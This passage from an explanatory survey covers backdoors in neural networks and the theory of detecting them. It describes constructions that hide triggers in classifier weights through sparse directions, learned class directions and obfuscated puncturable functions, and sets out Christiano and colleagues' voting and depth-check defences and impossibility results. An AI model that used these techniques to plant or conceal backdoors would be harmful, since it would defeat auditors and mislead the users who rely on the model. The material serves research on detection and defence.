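Because only the trainer knows z, the trainer could also use it benignly, by publishing it to prove who made the model. Anyone could then check the claim by comparing the model's outputs on the inputs 0 and z.

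Bogdanov and colleagues tried the backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale images of clothing. The first layer of their network reduced 784 pixels to 256 numbers, and a simple classifier using the network's output was about 89% accurate. In their illustration, adding the trigger to an image of a boot changed the network's output much less than replacing it with an image of another boot did. But √(256/784) is about 0.57, so at this size the theorem doesn't rule out a detector with a large advantage. They left a precise estimate for future work.

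They also tested the strength of the backdoor in a single layer with 100 inputs and 10, 20 or 30 outputs. The planted vector reduced the length of Az to between 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three search algorithms reached only 0.03 to 0.13. The planted values are far smaller than an honest matrix of that size would allow, so a detector with unlimited time could recognise the backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that efficient detectors might still fail, but have not proved it. They checked that the rows of one matrix looked normally distributed, but as with the Fourier backdoor, this is little evidence that the backdoor would evade a detector that looks for hidden directions.

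### Noise as a substitute for clean models

Most people who download a model get one whose weights were all trained. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) attack image classifiers of this kind, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, by changing only the fully connected layers at the end of the network.

The attacker picks a secret direction s that involves only a few of a layer's inputs. With 512 inputs, for example, s would involve at most 22. The attacker then changes some of the layer's weight vectors from w to

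w + η + ξs,

where η is random noise in every direction and ξ is a random number that sets the size of the change along s. A faint pattern added to the image pushes the network's internal values along s. Each altered layer passes the signal on along a new secret direction, and the last layer uses it to raise the score of the attacker's chosen class. Ordinary images have little component along s, so the change should affect them less.

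Choudhary and colleagues compare the backdoored model with a baseline version that contains the noise η but not the term ξs. They argue that if the noise is small enough, the baseline assigns every input to the same class as the original model. A sound detector must then classify the baseline as clean, and if it cannot distinguish the baseline from the backdoored model, it must classify the backdoored model as clean too.

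To tell the two apart, a detector must determine whether the added noise varies unusually along one sparse direction. This is the sparse PCA problem on which Goldwasser and colleagues based their ReLU backdoor. If that problem is hard, every efficient detector's advantage tends to zero as the layers grow wider, even if it sees all the weights and knows the data distribution.

The argument requires the original model's top score to exceed the others by a margin too large for the noise to overcome. This cannot be true of every input, because a continuous classifier that uses more than one class has inputs on which two classes tie. The condition is more plausible for a limited set of inputs, such as realistic images.

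In tests on CIFAR-10, the trigger succeeded on 99.5% of images for a simple convolutional network, 93.5% for a ResNet-18 and 99.6% for a small vision transformer. Choudhary and colleagues tested three detectors on nine combinations of network and dataset: Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN. All three try to reconstruct a trigger, either in the image or in the network's internal features. The detectors' average advantage was 0.12, which corresponds to classifying about 56% of models correctly.

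The backdoored models were 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than clean ones. Because the reference is supposed to classify images exactly as the original does, an auditor who knew the original's accuracy could treat a drop of eight points as a sign of tampering. The theorem describes what happens as layers grow, and it does not guarantee that the change will be hidden in a network of this size.

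### Backdoors along directions the network has already learned

Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training would not produce Choudhary and colleagues' reference model. They also note that the proof relies on ReLU activations, while many modern networks use other functions. Their own attack does not need an artificial reference model, but it has no proof of undetectability.

The attack relies on the fact that a classifier must learn internal directions that separate its classes. The attacker adds an extra linear layer before the output and trains the network normally. The attacker then fits a linear classifier to the extra layer's activations on two classes, such as cats and dogs, to find the direction that leads from one class to the other. Keeping only the largest entries of that direction gives a sparse vector ν, and the attacker multiplies the layer's weights by a matrix that increases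 their variance along ν. Finally, the attacker merges the extra layer into the output layer to restore the network's original architecture. Adding a faint pattern to an image of a cat then pushes its activations along ν until the network classifies it as a dog.

To detect this, an auditor would have to decide whether the weights came from the distribution of clean trained networks or that of altered ones. Both distributions are unknown, and Eggen and colleagues conjecture that the test is intractable in practice. But an unknown distribution may still be learnable from examples, so an auditor who could train many similar networks might discover what clean output layers normally look like.

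The direction ν is also easier to guess than the random secrets in the other constructions, because it comes from the source and target classes. With ten classes, there are only 90 possible source-target pairs. An auditor with suitable images could estimate all 90 directions and check the weights along each one. The check might fail if clean networks vary just as much along these directions, but the hardness of sparse PCA for random hidden directions does not establish that it would.

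Eggen and colleagues tested the attack on ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, using natural photographs and medical images. They report high success rates and almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. They also tested five defences, none of which neutralised the backdoor without making the model unusable. Neural Cleanse and SmoothInv try to reconstruct the trigger, while the other three prune and retrain the network, clip extreme weights, or add noise to the weights. The defence results apply only to these five methods, whereas the theorems cover every efficient method within their assumptions.

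### Which clean models should count?

The following table sets out what each construction offers. In every case, the detector can read all the weights.

| Construction | Models covered | Limit on the detector | Main assumptions | Clean models for comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draguns and colleagues | Transformer language models with built-in cryptographic modules | Polynomial time | The cryptography is secure | None needed | Nobody can elicit the trigger, but an auditor may notice the circuit |
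| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network or language model, once obfuscated | Polynomial time | Obfuscation and one-way functions exist; for text, also a way to hide messages | Honest models, also obfuscated | Proved, with negligible advantage |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and whole-number inputs | None | None for undetectability; hard lattice problems for the trainer's exclusive power | Honest models with the same design | Proved, with advantage of about √(m/n) |
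| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers that end in fully connected ReLU layers | Polynomial time | Sparse PCA is hard; the original classifies by a clear margin | The original model with added noise | Proved, with advantage tending to zero |
| Eggen and colleagues | Trained image classifiers, tested on two architectures | Practical methods | An unproved conjecture | Ordinary trained models, with unknown distribution | Conjectured, and tested against five defences |

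Choudhary and colleagues defend their artificial baseline by arguing that a detector's verdict should depend only on how a model behaves. If the noisy reference behaves well, rejecting it is a mistake, whether or not anyone would produce such a model. This argument is sound against a detector that is claimed never to reject a harmless model.

A model-sharing platform does not have to make that promise. If honest developers never add this kind of noise, the platform can reject every model that contains it without rejecting any honest ones, provided it can recognise the noise. The proof does not establish whether the platform can do so, because both of the models being compared are noisy. If the attacker started from a public model, the platform could compare the weights with the original and ask why they had changed.

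A buyer need not refuse the design of Bogdanov and colleagues either. As with the Fourier backdoor, the buyer could prevent the attack by supplying the random numbers, in this case those in the matrix A.

None of the proofs covers a standard language model whose weights all come from ordinary training. The construction by Kalavasis and colleagues requires obfuscation, the one by Draguns and colleagues leaves a circuit that an auditor might notice, and the other three apply to different kinds of network.

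## Run-time detection by distilling and voting

An auditor who can only query Snoogle's classifier cannot detect the signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, but anyone who uses the backdoor must send the bank an application containing a valid signature. The bank can judge that application without finding the signature check. It can train several classifiers on the outputs of Snoogle's classifier for ordinary applications, then run them on the suspicious one. Their training data almost certainly contains no valid signatures, so their outputs should be close to what Snoogle's classifier would produce without its backdoor. If most of them give a different result from Snoogle's classifier, the bank has reason to reject the application. Christiano and colleagues worked out when this kind of defence succeeds.

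### The game

Their analysis concerns a class F of functions that take n bits as input and answer 0 or 1, such as all decision trees of a certain size or all neural networks of a certain design. The Alignment Research Center suggests thinking of a model with longer outputs as one that the defender reads a bit at a time. The attacker knows the defender's detection strategy before the game begins. The moves are as follows:

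1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of ordinary inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker, knowing x*, chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f on x*, but on a random input from D it may differ with probability at most ε.
4. A fair coin decides what the defender receives. It is either f with a fresh random input x from D, or f* with the trigger x*.
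5. The defender accepts or rejects.

The defender wins by accepting the clean pair or rejecting the backdoored one, or if f* breaks the rules in step 3. The defender sees the full description of the function and can draw as many random inputs from D as needed, along with the function's outputs on them. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some detection strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

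### Why chance picks the trigger, and when

The order of the moves matters. For example, suppose that D is uniform and that each function in F returns 1 on exactly one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) possible inputs and 0 on all the others.

If the attacker could choose the original function f after seeing x*, they would choose one that answers 1 only on x*. For f*, they would choose a function that answers 1 only on some other random input, in effect removing the exceptional behaviour on x* from the original. The two functions differ on two inputs, so ε is about two in a million. In both the clean and backdoored cases, the defender receives a function with its single 1 in a random place, and an unrelated input on which the function answers 0. Apart from rare coincidences, which the attacker can imitate, the two cases look identical, so no amount of computing can distinguish them.

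Under the actual rules, the attacker has to commit to f first. Suppose f returns 1 only on input a. The trigger x* is then almost certainly a different input, on which f returns 0. The attacker must therefore choose the only function in the class that returns 1 on x*, and that function returns 0 everywhere else. The defender can win by rejecting whenever the function returns 1 on the given input. A clean function would cause a false alarm only if the random input happened to be a, which has a one-in-a-million chance.

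The attacker must also learn the trigger before choosing f*. If the attacker chose f* first, the probability that the two functions differ on a trigger drawn from D would be at most ε, and the attacker would nearly always lose.

Real attackers choose their triggers, but in the game the trigger is drawn at random from D. The attacker's method must therefore work for whatever trigger is drawn, and the trigger is a typical input instead of an odd string such as "tq". The Alignment Research Center describes the random trigger as a simple stand-in for whatever really distinguishes an original model from a tampered one. The game needs some such asymmetry, but this one favours the defender.

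### How rare the disagreement must be

The limit on ε depends on how flexible the class is, which the VC dimension measures. A class shatters a set of inputs if its functions can label that set in every possible way, and the VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. For example, rules of the form "approve if income is at least t" can label any one applicant either way, but they cannot approve the poorer of two applicants and refuse the richer, so their VC dimension is 1. Rules that approve only the incomes between two limits have a VC dimension of 2.

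Let d be the VC dimension of F. Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender with unlimited computing time can win with probability at least

max(½, 1 − 15dε),

and that no defender can guarantee more than

max(½, 1 − ½(d − 1)ε).

It follows that the defender's confidence approaches 1 exactly when ε becomes small compared with 1/d. For a class with a VC dimension of 1,000, the formulas give these values:

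| Disagreement rate ε | Success the defender can guarantee | Upper limit for any defender |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 99.85% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 1 million | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% (guessing) | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% (guessing) | 50.05% |

At one in 10,000, the formula 1 − 15dε gives −0.5, so it provides no guarantee. The best possible defender might still do well, since the proof doesn't rule out any success rate between 50% and 95%.

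The upper limit comes from an attacker who exploits the flexibility of the class. Take a class that shatters 1,001 inputs, and let ε be one in 10,000. The attacker gives 1,000 of those inputs a probability of 1/10,000 each, or 10% in total, and gives the remaining input, s, the other 90%. The attacker labels s with 0 and the other inputs at random. Because the class shatters the inputs, it always contains a function with those labels. To insert the backdoor, the attacker reverses only the label of x*. The labelling is still random after this change, so the defender learns nothing from it. The defender always wins when x* is s, because the attacker cannot insert a valid backdoor there, and wins half the time otherwise, for an overall success rate of 95%.

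According to the Alignment Research Center, a neural network's VC dimension is roughly its number of parameters. For a network with 8 billion parameters, the guarantee would then beat guessing only if ε were below about four in a trillion. With ε at one in a billion, the upper limit is already 50%, so some attacker with that class of functions could defeat any detector if the distribution and original function suited the attack. The Center also notes that neural networks usually learn from far fewer examples than VC theory requires. A detector built on learning may therefore perform much better than the formula suggests.

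### Training the voters

The Alignment Research Center calls the strategy behind the guarantee "distillation plus ensembling". The defender receives a function f′ and an input x′.

1. The defender draws a sample of inputs from D and records the answers that f′ gives.
2. A learning algorithm uses this sample, and nothing else about f′, to predict the answer on x′.
3. The defender repeats both steps many times with fresh samples.
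4. If more than half of the predictions differ from f′(x′), the defender rejects. Otherwise the defender accepts.

If f′ is the clean function, the predictions should mostly match its answer on x*. If f′ is backdoored, it still agrees with the original on nearly every input in D, so a small sample of its answers probably matches the original's. The predictions then estimate f(x*), which by definition differs from the backdoored answer f*(x*). The defender needs only black-box access to f′ and the ability to draw inputs from D.

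For step 2, Christiano and colleagues use an algorithm that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994. Given m − 1 labelled examples of any function in the class, it mispredicts the function's answer on a new random input with probability at most d/m. This bound holds only on average over D, so the proof needs a random trigger. An attacker who could choose x* could pick an input on which the algorithm nearly always fails.

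Suppose the honest version of Snoogle's classifier refuses every application from one sanctioned person, and Snoogle removes this refusal. Classifiers trained on ordinary applications would not have learned the exception. When the sanctioned person applied, these classifiers would vote for approval along with the tampered classifier, and the detector would accept.

### Why each sample must be small

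More training data would make each voter more accurate, but also more likely to be trained on an input where f and f* differ. A voter trained on even one such input could learn the backdoor, so the proof counts every such voter as wrong.

With a VC dimension of 1,000 and ε of one in a million, the choice of sample size has these effects:

| Examples per voter | Bound on a voter's own error | Chance that the sample includes a disagreement |
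|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 100% | 0.1% |
| 20,000 | 5% | 2% |
| 200,000 | 0.5% | 18% |
| 10 million | 0.01% | 99.995% |

Christiano and colleagues set the sample size at about 1/(5ε), here 200,000, which keeps the chance of a disagreement below one in five. The 98.5% in the earlier table then comes from three calculations.

In the clean case, each voter is wrong with probability at most 0.5%, so the false-alarm rate is at most 1%, even if the voters all tend to make errors on the same inputs. If a majority were wrong more than 1% of the time, the average voter would be wrong more than 0.5% of the time.

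In the backdoored case, the detector can fail only if at least half the voters are wrong. Then at least a quarter must have encountered a disagreement, or at least a quarter must have made an ordinary error. By the same reasoning as before, the probability that at least a quarter make an ordinary error is at most 2%.

Disagreements behave differently, because each voter's sample is independent of the others. Out of 2,000 voters, about 360 would typically see a disagreement, and the chance of 500 or more is below 0.005%. The defender can make this probability arbitrarily small by adding voters. The defender therefore misses at most about 2% of triggers, and averaging 1% and 2% gives a failure rate of 1.5%.

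The 2,000 samples contain 400 million examples in total, including about 400 disagreements. A single student trained on all the examples would have hundreds of chances to learn the backdoor. Dividing the examples among many students limits the backdoor to a minority of the students.

The false-alarm rate would matter more to a bank than it does in the game, where the trigger appears half the time. If only one application in a million contained the trigger, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 10,000 false alarms for every real trigger. The bank could lower the rate by requiring more than a bare majority to reject an application, but it would then miss more triggers.

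The voters must also learn from the model's answers alone. In the formal game, a function outputs a single bit, so there are no probabilities to learn from. Training the voters on a real model's logits would make them better for the same amount of data, but De Muri and colleagues found that a backdoor whose trigger is made of common words can pass through logits even when the full trigger never appears in the data. Every voter might then inherit the backdoor from a sample that looked clean, and the attacker would win the vote.

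### The origin of the voting method

The proof adapts a defence against poisoned training data from *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022). The attacker knows the test input in advance and may replace a share η of the learner's n training examples to make the learner misclassify it. The learner splits the training data into about 7ηn parts, trains a separate classifier on each and takes a majority vote.

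Suppose the attacker replaces 100 examples out of a million, and the learner splits the data into 700 parts of about 1,430 examples each. However the attacker distributes the replacements, they can spoil at most 100 of the 700 classifiers, so another 250 would have to err on their own before the vote could fail. Larger parts would make each classifier more accurate, but there would be fewer classifiers, so the attacker could spoil a larger share.

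Hanneke and colleagues proved that the resulting error is at most a constant times dη, where d is again the VC dimension, and that no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor on every distribution. This assumes that some function in the class fits the clean data perfectly. If even the best function makes errors, any deterministic learner can be forced to have at least roughly twice the best function's error rate.

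The vote count also provides a certificate for each prediction. If the classifiers split 600 to 100, an attacker would have to change 250 votes to force a tie. Each replaced example can change at most one vote, because the parts do not overlap. The learner can therefore guarantee that replacing up to 249 examples would not have changed the answer.

In the backdoor game, the disagreement rate ε takes the place of the share of poisoned data. The attacker can change the function directly, in any way the class allows, instead of having to work through the training data. The defender can use f′ to label unlimited new examples, and so can add voters without shrinking each voter's sample, whereas the learner in the poisoning problem has to divide a fixed supply of data among the voters.

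### Sampling a similar function

Christiano and colleagues describe another detector that does not train anything from scratch. It draws a random function h from the class, favouring those close to f′, and rejects if h(x′) differs from f′(x′). The probability of drawing h is proportional to

P(h) exp(−m|h − f′|),

where |h − f′| is the share of inputs in D on which h and f′ differ, P is a prior distribution over the class and m controls how strongly the draw favours nearby functions. Physicists call this form a Boltzmann distribution.

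The defender does not trust f′ on any single input but knows that it is close to f overall, so the defender consults functions near f′. Replacing f with f* moves the centre of the distribution by at most ε, which changes the probability of drawing any particular h by a factor of at most exp(2mε). With m = 1/ε, this bound is about 7.4. So if functions drawn near f rarely err on x*, functions drawn near f* rarely err on it either.

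With a suitable prior, the failure probability is at most a constant times dε log(1/dε). For a VC dimension d of 1,000 and an ε of one in a million, the logarithm is about 7, so the guarantee is somewhat weaker than the one for voting. But the defender needs only one draw instead of hundreds or thousands of trained voters. The defender can also measure how often functions drawn near f′ disagree with f′ on ordinary inputs, instead of relying on a worst-case bound.

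The researchers suggest approximating the draw for a neural network by adding random noise to its weights. They consider this more promising than repeated training for catching real backdoors, but they did not test either method on a trained network.

### When the defender's time is limited

Neither guarantee is practical as it stands. The 1994 prediction algorithm takes exponential time because it searches through ways of assigning directions to the edges of a very large graph. In a 2024 talk, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center argued for studying defenders with unlimited computing power because methods that need less computation can sometimes approximate an algorithm that needs far more. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, is the obvious substitute for an optimal learner.

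For some classes, the defender can replace the slow algorithm without losing the guarantee. In "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant defined in 1984, an algorithm must work for every function in the class and every distribution D. Given random labelled examples, it must produce a hypothesis whose error rate is below any chosen level, and it must succeed with any chosen probability below 1. A class is efficiently PAC learnable if it has such an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially as the inputs get longer and the requirements get stricter.

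Christiano and colleagues define efficient defendability similarly. For any δ, a detector that runs in time polynomial in n and 1/δ must win with probability at least 1 − δ whenever ε is below one divided by some polynomial in n and 1/δ. Without a condition on ε, even a defender with unlimited computing power would fail.

Every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable, because the defender can use the efficient learner to train the voters. To win 99% of the time, the defender sets the learner's error rate and failure probability to 1/1,200 each, so that a voter mispredicts a random input with probability at most 1/600. By the calculations above, ordinary errors then reduce the defender's chance of winning by at most half a percentage point, and with 922 voters, disagreements reduce it by less than another half point. If the learner needs 50,000 examples for this, the defence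 works for ε up to about four in a million.

In this defence, the students learn what the function does on ordinary inputs. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) studies a different game, in which the defender receives inputs labelled by whether they satisfy the trigger condition and tries to learn that condition. The labels give this defender a large advantage over the one in Christiano and colleagues' game, who never sees an input marked as a trigger. The paper acknowledges that access to the weights does not supply representative examples of triggers. In practice, these examples come from red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model, or from investigating past attacks. An attacker can make such examples scarce by choosing a rare trigger.

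### Easy to defend but hard to learn

A class can also be defendable without being learnable. The proof by Christiano and colleagues uses a random oracle, an imaginary device that any program can query and that returns a fixed but random bit for each possible query. Each function in the class has an n-bit key K. To compute its output on an input x, the function queries the oracle on K followed by x.

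No efficient algorithm can learn such a function from examples, since the answers on some inputs don't help it predict the answers on others. An algorithm with unlimited time could try all 2ⁿ keys and keep the one that fits the examples. Shattering more than n inputs would take more than 2ⁿ functions, so the VC dimension is at most n. Learning is therefore hard because of the computation it requires, not because of a shortage of examples.

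A defender can win on this class by accepting everything, because the attacker has no valid f* to offer. A valid f* must agree with f almost everywhere, but with n = 20 and a uniform D, two functions with different keys differ on about 524,000 of the roughly one million inputs, give or take a few thousand even for the most similar pairs.

No backdoor can exist in this class, so the researchers also defend a larger one, in which each function also stores one exceptional input and a fixed answer for it. The attacker can always insert a backdoor by making x* the exception, but the defender can read the function's description and reject if x′ is the stored exception. In a clean function, a random input almost never matches the exception. Learning the larger class is still infeasible, so training voters could not provide this defense.

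The example depends on the random oracle. Without it, the functions could use a fixed table of random bits, but the table would be exponentially large, so no efficient program could store it. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that a pseudorandom function, which computes random-looking bits from a short key, could replace the oracle if one-way functions exist. The obstacle is that two keys might produce nearly identical functions, and the attacker could then use one as a backdoored version of the other.

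### Decision trees

Decision trees are a more natural class for which defence is faster than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no questions to the input, each depending on the previous answer, until it reaches a leaf that holds the output. The tree's size is its number of leaves, and a leaf's depth is the number of different questions on the way to it. The result of Christiano and colleagues applies when D is uniform, so that every answer is equally likely to be yes or no. A fraction 2⁻ᵏ of all inputs then reaches a given leaf at depth k.

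The detector follows x′ down the tree and rejects it if the leaf it reaches is too deep. For a tree with at most s leaves and a permitted failure rate δ, it rejects if the leaf's depth k satisfies 2⁻ᵏ ≤ δ/s. With 1,000 leaves and δ = 1%, δ/s is one in 100,000, so the detector rejects any input that reaches a leaf at depth 17 or more. A balanced tree of that size has a depth of about 10.

False alarms are rare because the tree has few leaves. Each leaf at depth 17 or more receives less than one input in 100,000, so even 1,000 such leaves would together receive less than 1% of inputs.

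The detector catches triggers because a backdoor at a shallow leaf affects many inputs, which makes it conspicuous. Suppose that x* reaches a leaf at depth j in the original tree and at depth k in the backdoored one. At least 2⁻⁽ʲ⁺ᵏ⁾ of all inputs share x*'s answers to the questions on both paths, since there are at most j + k such questions. Each of these inputs reaches the same two leaves as x*, so the two trees disagree on all of them, and their share cannot exceed ε.

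The guarantee requires ε to be below (δ/s)², here one in ten billion, so j + k must be at least 34. The random trigger reaches a leaf at depth 16 or less in the original tree at least 99% of the time. When it does, its leaf in the backdoored tree must be at depth 18 or more, so the detector rejects it. If the original leaf were at depth 10, the new one would have to be at depth 24 or more to isolate so few inputs.

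This detector needs no samples and takes about as much computation as running the tree once, but it requires a stricter limit on ε. With 34 yes-or-no features, there are roughly 2⁸¹⁰⁰ trees with up to 1,000 leaves, so the VC dimension is at most about 8,100. A defender with unlimited computation could therefore use the voting method to reach the same 99% with an ε about 800 times larger.

Researchers do not know whether decision trees can be learned efficiently from random examples, even under a uniform distribution. Efficient algorithms exist for learners who can choose inputs and see the tree's outputs. A defender who has the tree can compute those outputs, so the voting method already gives an efficient defence. But the learning algorithms generally need at least as many outputs as the tree has input features, while the depth check evaluates the tree on a single input.

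The argument depends on the uniform distribution. If two features always had the same value, testing the second after the first would add depth without narrowing down the inputs. Ordinary inputs could then reach a deep leaf, and the depth check would raise false alarms. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar checks would work for other functions that are constant on large regions, perhaps even under other distributions, but they have not proved it.

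### Formulas and shallow circuits

The depth check is what Christiano and colleagues call a mechanistic defence, because it examines how the function computes its answer on x′ instead of comparing that answer with a prediction. An analogous check for Boolean formulas, which combine inputs using "and", "or" and "not", would look at the values entering each operation and reject if some combination was very unusual. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check.

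With four inputs, the original formula is "x₃ and x₄", and the backdoored formula is

(((x₁ or (x₄ and x₂)) and x₂) or (x₄ and x₃)) and x₃.

This simplifies to "(x₁ and x₂ and x₃) or (x₃ and x₄)", which differs from the original only when the first three inputs are 1 and the last is 0. The same pattern extends to any number of inputs. With 40 inputs, the two formulas disagree on only one of about a trillion possible combinations. Yet when the inputs are random, every operation in the backdoored formula receives each possible combination of values at least one time in eight, so the trigger causes nothing unusual at any single operation.

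The simplified formula reveals the backdoor because it contains a part that is true only when the first 39 inputs are all 1. A defender might therefore rewrite formulas before checking them, but no known rewriting method exposes every such backdoor.

The difficulty bears on the main question Christiano and colleagues leave open, which is whether polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth are efficiently defendable. The longest chain of operations in such a circuit grows only as the logarithm of the number of inputs, so doubling the inputs adds a fixed number of steps. These circuits compute exactly the same functions as polynomial-size Boolean formulas. For polynomial-size circuits of unrestricted depth, the researchers prove under cryptographic assumptions that efficient run-time detection is impossible.

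Training voters does not guarantee the defender success, because even shallow circuits (the class NC¹) are too complex to learn efficiently. An efficient PAC learner for them could be used to compute cube roots modulo a large number whose prime factors are secret, a problem closely related to the security of RSA encryption. Pseudorandom functions provide further evidence. No efficient algorithm can learn one from its outputs, since it could then distinguish those outputs from random bits. *Pseudorandom Functions in NC^1 from LWE/LPN/CDH* (2026) constructs such functions as shallow circuits from several standard assumptions, including the hardness of LWE.

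But the functions with a stored exception were just as impossible to learn, and a defender could protect them by reading the exception. To prove that shallow circuits are not defendable, someone would have to show that an attacker can change a shallow circuit's answer on one input and hide the change from a defender who has both the circuit and the input. Proving that they are defendable would probably require a mechanistic defence that works on formulas like Read's. The question still appears to be open as of October 2026.

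## When run-time detection is intractable, and what help changes

Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient run-time detector can protect the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. In the attack used in the proof, the original and backdoored circuits differ on exactly one of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, yet every polynomial-time detector does at most negligibly better than guessing. The result matters for neural networks because Boolean circuits can express essentially the same functions as they can.

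The attack succeeds only because the defender's time is limited, not because the defender lacks information. With n = 128 and a VC dimension d of a billion, for example, a defender with unlimited time could use the voting method and would lose with probability at most 15dε, or about 4 × 10⁻²⁹.

### A random-looking function with one answer missing

The attack starts from a pseudorandom function, which maps a secret key K and an input x to a bit C_K(x). Without K, no efficient algorithm can distinguish this bit from a coin flip.

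If the function is also puncturable, the owner of K can make a punctured key, Punc(K, x*), that computes the correct bit on every input except x*. To someone who holds only the punctured key, the correct bit on x* still looks random.

Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali published a construction with this property in 1986. It starts with K at the root of a tree and uses a pseudorandom generator to expand each seed into two child seeds, for n levels. To compute C_K(x), the owner follows the bits of x down the tree, going left for 0 and right for 1, and outputs the first bit of the last seed.

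Suppose the inputs have three bits and the owner punctures the key at 101. The punctured key consists of the seeds for branches 0, 11 and 100. The seed for 0 gives the outputs for inputs 000 to 011, the seed for 11 gives those for 110 and 111, and the seed for 100 gives the output for 100. None of these seeds helps predict the output for 101, because the generator's two outputs look independent. For 128-bit inputs, the punctured key has only 128 seeds but covers every input except one.

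### The attack and its proof

The attacker chooses a uniform distribution for D, picks K at random and uses an obfuscated circuit for C_K as the original function f. After the trigger x* is drawn at random, the attacker builds the backdoored circuit f* from the punctured key and a stored wrong output for x*. The proof also uses an intermediate circuit, f̃, which is obfuscated like the other two but never given to the defender.

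| Circuit | Answer on inputs other than x* | Answer on x* |
|---|---|---|
| f, original | C_K(x), from the full key | C_K(x*), from the full key |
| f̃, intermediate | C_K(x), from the punctured key | C_K(x*), stored in the circuit |
| f*, backdoored | C_K(x), from the punctured key | 1 − C_K(x*), stored in the circuit |

The defender must distinguish the clean pair (f, x), where x is a random input, from the backdoored pair (f*, x*). The proof gets from one to the other through three changes that no efficient detector can notice:

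1. Replace (f, x) with (f, x*). The attacker fixed f before chance drew x*, so x* has no more connection with f than any other random input. The two pairs have exactly the same distribution.
2. Replace (f, x*) with (f̃, x*). The circuits f and f̃ give the same answer on every input. If the attacker pads them to the same size before obfuscating them, obfuscation makes them indistinguishable, even to someone who knows x*.
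3. Replace (f̃, x*) with (f*, x*). Only the stored bit changes, and without the full key nobody can efficiently tell whether that bit is right.

The last step needs a further argument because the defender sees an obfuscated circuit instead of the punctured key. Suppose a detector could distinguish f̃ from f*. Someone who held x*, the punctured key and a bit b could then test whether b was the true value of C_K(x*) or a coin flip. They would build a circuit that stores b as its answer for x*, obfuscate it and run the detector. The circuit would be an f̃ if b were the true value, and an f̃ or an f* with equal probability if b were a coin flip. The test would therefore have half the detector's advantage, which contradicts the security of the punctured key.

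Requiring the attacker to commit to f before seeing the trigger makes defence possible for simpler classes, but it does not hinder the attacker here.

The attacker can use a fixed key K instead of picking one at random during the game. If a detector wins barely more than half the time on average over all keys, it does no better than that average on at least one key, and the attacker can choose that key.

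### Why the circuit and the trigger are not enough

The defender in this game has a complete description of the circuit and an input x′ that may be the trigger, and can run the circuit on any input. Running it on x′ gives a single bit. To tell whether that bit is wrong, the defender would need to know the correct bit, which looks random to anyone without K.

Training voters does not help, because no efficient learner can predict a pseudorandom function. The voters' predictions on x′ would be no better than coin flips, so the defender would raise false alarms about half the time and miss the trigger about half the time. Reading the circuit does not help either. In the class of functions with a stored exception, the defender could win by checking whether x′ was the exception, but here obfuscation hides whether the circuit has an exception at all.

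The attack needs both obfuscation and puncturing. Without obfuscation, the punctured key would reveal the backdoor, because the missing branch of the tree shows which input the attacker removed. Without puncturing, the attacker would have to obfuscate a circuit that contained the full key and a wrong answer for x*. That circuit and f compute different functions, and indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees nothing about circuits that differ on even one input. The Alignment Research Center adds that a "private" puncturable function, whose punctured key conceals the missing input, might also be enough for the attack.

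A defender with unlimited time could defeat this attacker by searching all 2ⁿ keys for one that matches the circuit on the other inputs, then using it to compute the correct answer for x′.

### How far the theorem reaches

Like the obfuscated networks of Kalavasis and colleagues, this attack is impractical for now. It assumes that obfuscation exists, which is a fairly strong but respectable assumption. *Candidate Indistinguishability Obfuscation and Functional Encryption for all circuits* (Garg, Gentry and colleagues, 2013) gave the first plausible method for obfuscating any circuit. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) then proved that obfuscation exists if four problems are hard even for algorithms that take much longer than polynomial time. The problems are Learning With Errors, a similar problem in which only a small share of the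 samples contain any error, a problem about the mathematical groups used in some encryption schemes, and breaking a pseudorandom generator in which each output bit depends on only a few input bits. A large quantum computer could solve the group problem, so this proof would not hold against one.

The choice of original function limits the theorem more. That function's outputs look random, so it would be useless to a bank as a classifier. The theorem shows that no efficient detector works for every polynomial-size circuit, but it leaves open whether one could work for all the loan classifiers a bank might buy. A useful classifier follows patterns that a student model can often learn from examples, and an efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable.

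### Attackers who can only poison the data

The attacker in the theorem writes the backdoored function directly. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* considers a weaker attacker, who can affect the model only through the labels of its training examples. Suppose this attacker labels m inputs according to whether they satisfy a secret trigger rule, and ordinary training on those examples produces a model that follows the rule on new inputs. A defender with m such labelled examples could train a model the same way to recognise triggers. Successful poisoning is therefore a way of learning the rule, so it cannot install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn.

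The argument requires everything else in training, including the starting weights and random numbers, to be independent of the secret rule. It also requires the training inputs to come from the distribution on which the attacker will use the backdoor. The known cryptographic backdoors all break one of these conditions. For example, the signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues modifies the model directly, and their Fourier backdoor is inserted through the random numbers.

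In an experiment on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. The backdoor rule multiplied each number by its own secret weight, added the results and took the remainder after division by 1,024. The list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. The weights picked out a single secret position in the easy version and were all random in the hard version.

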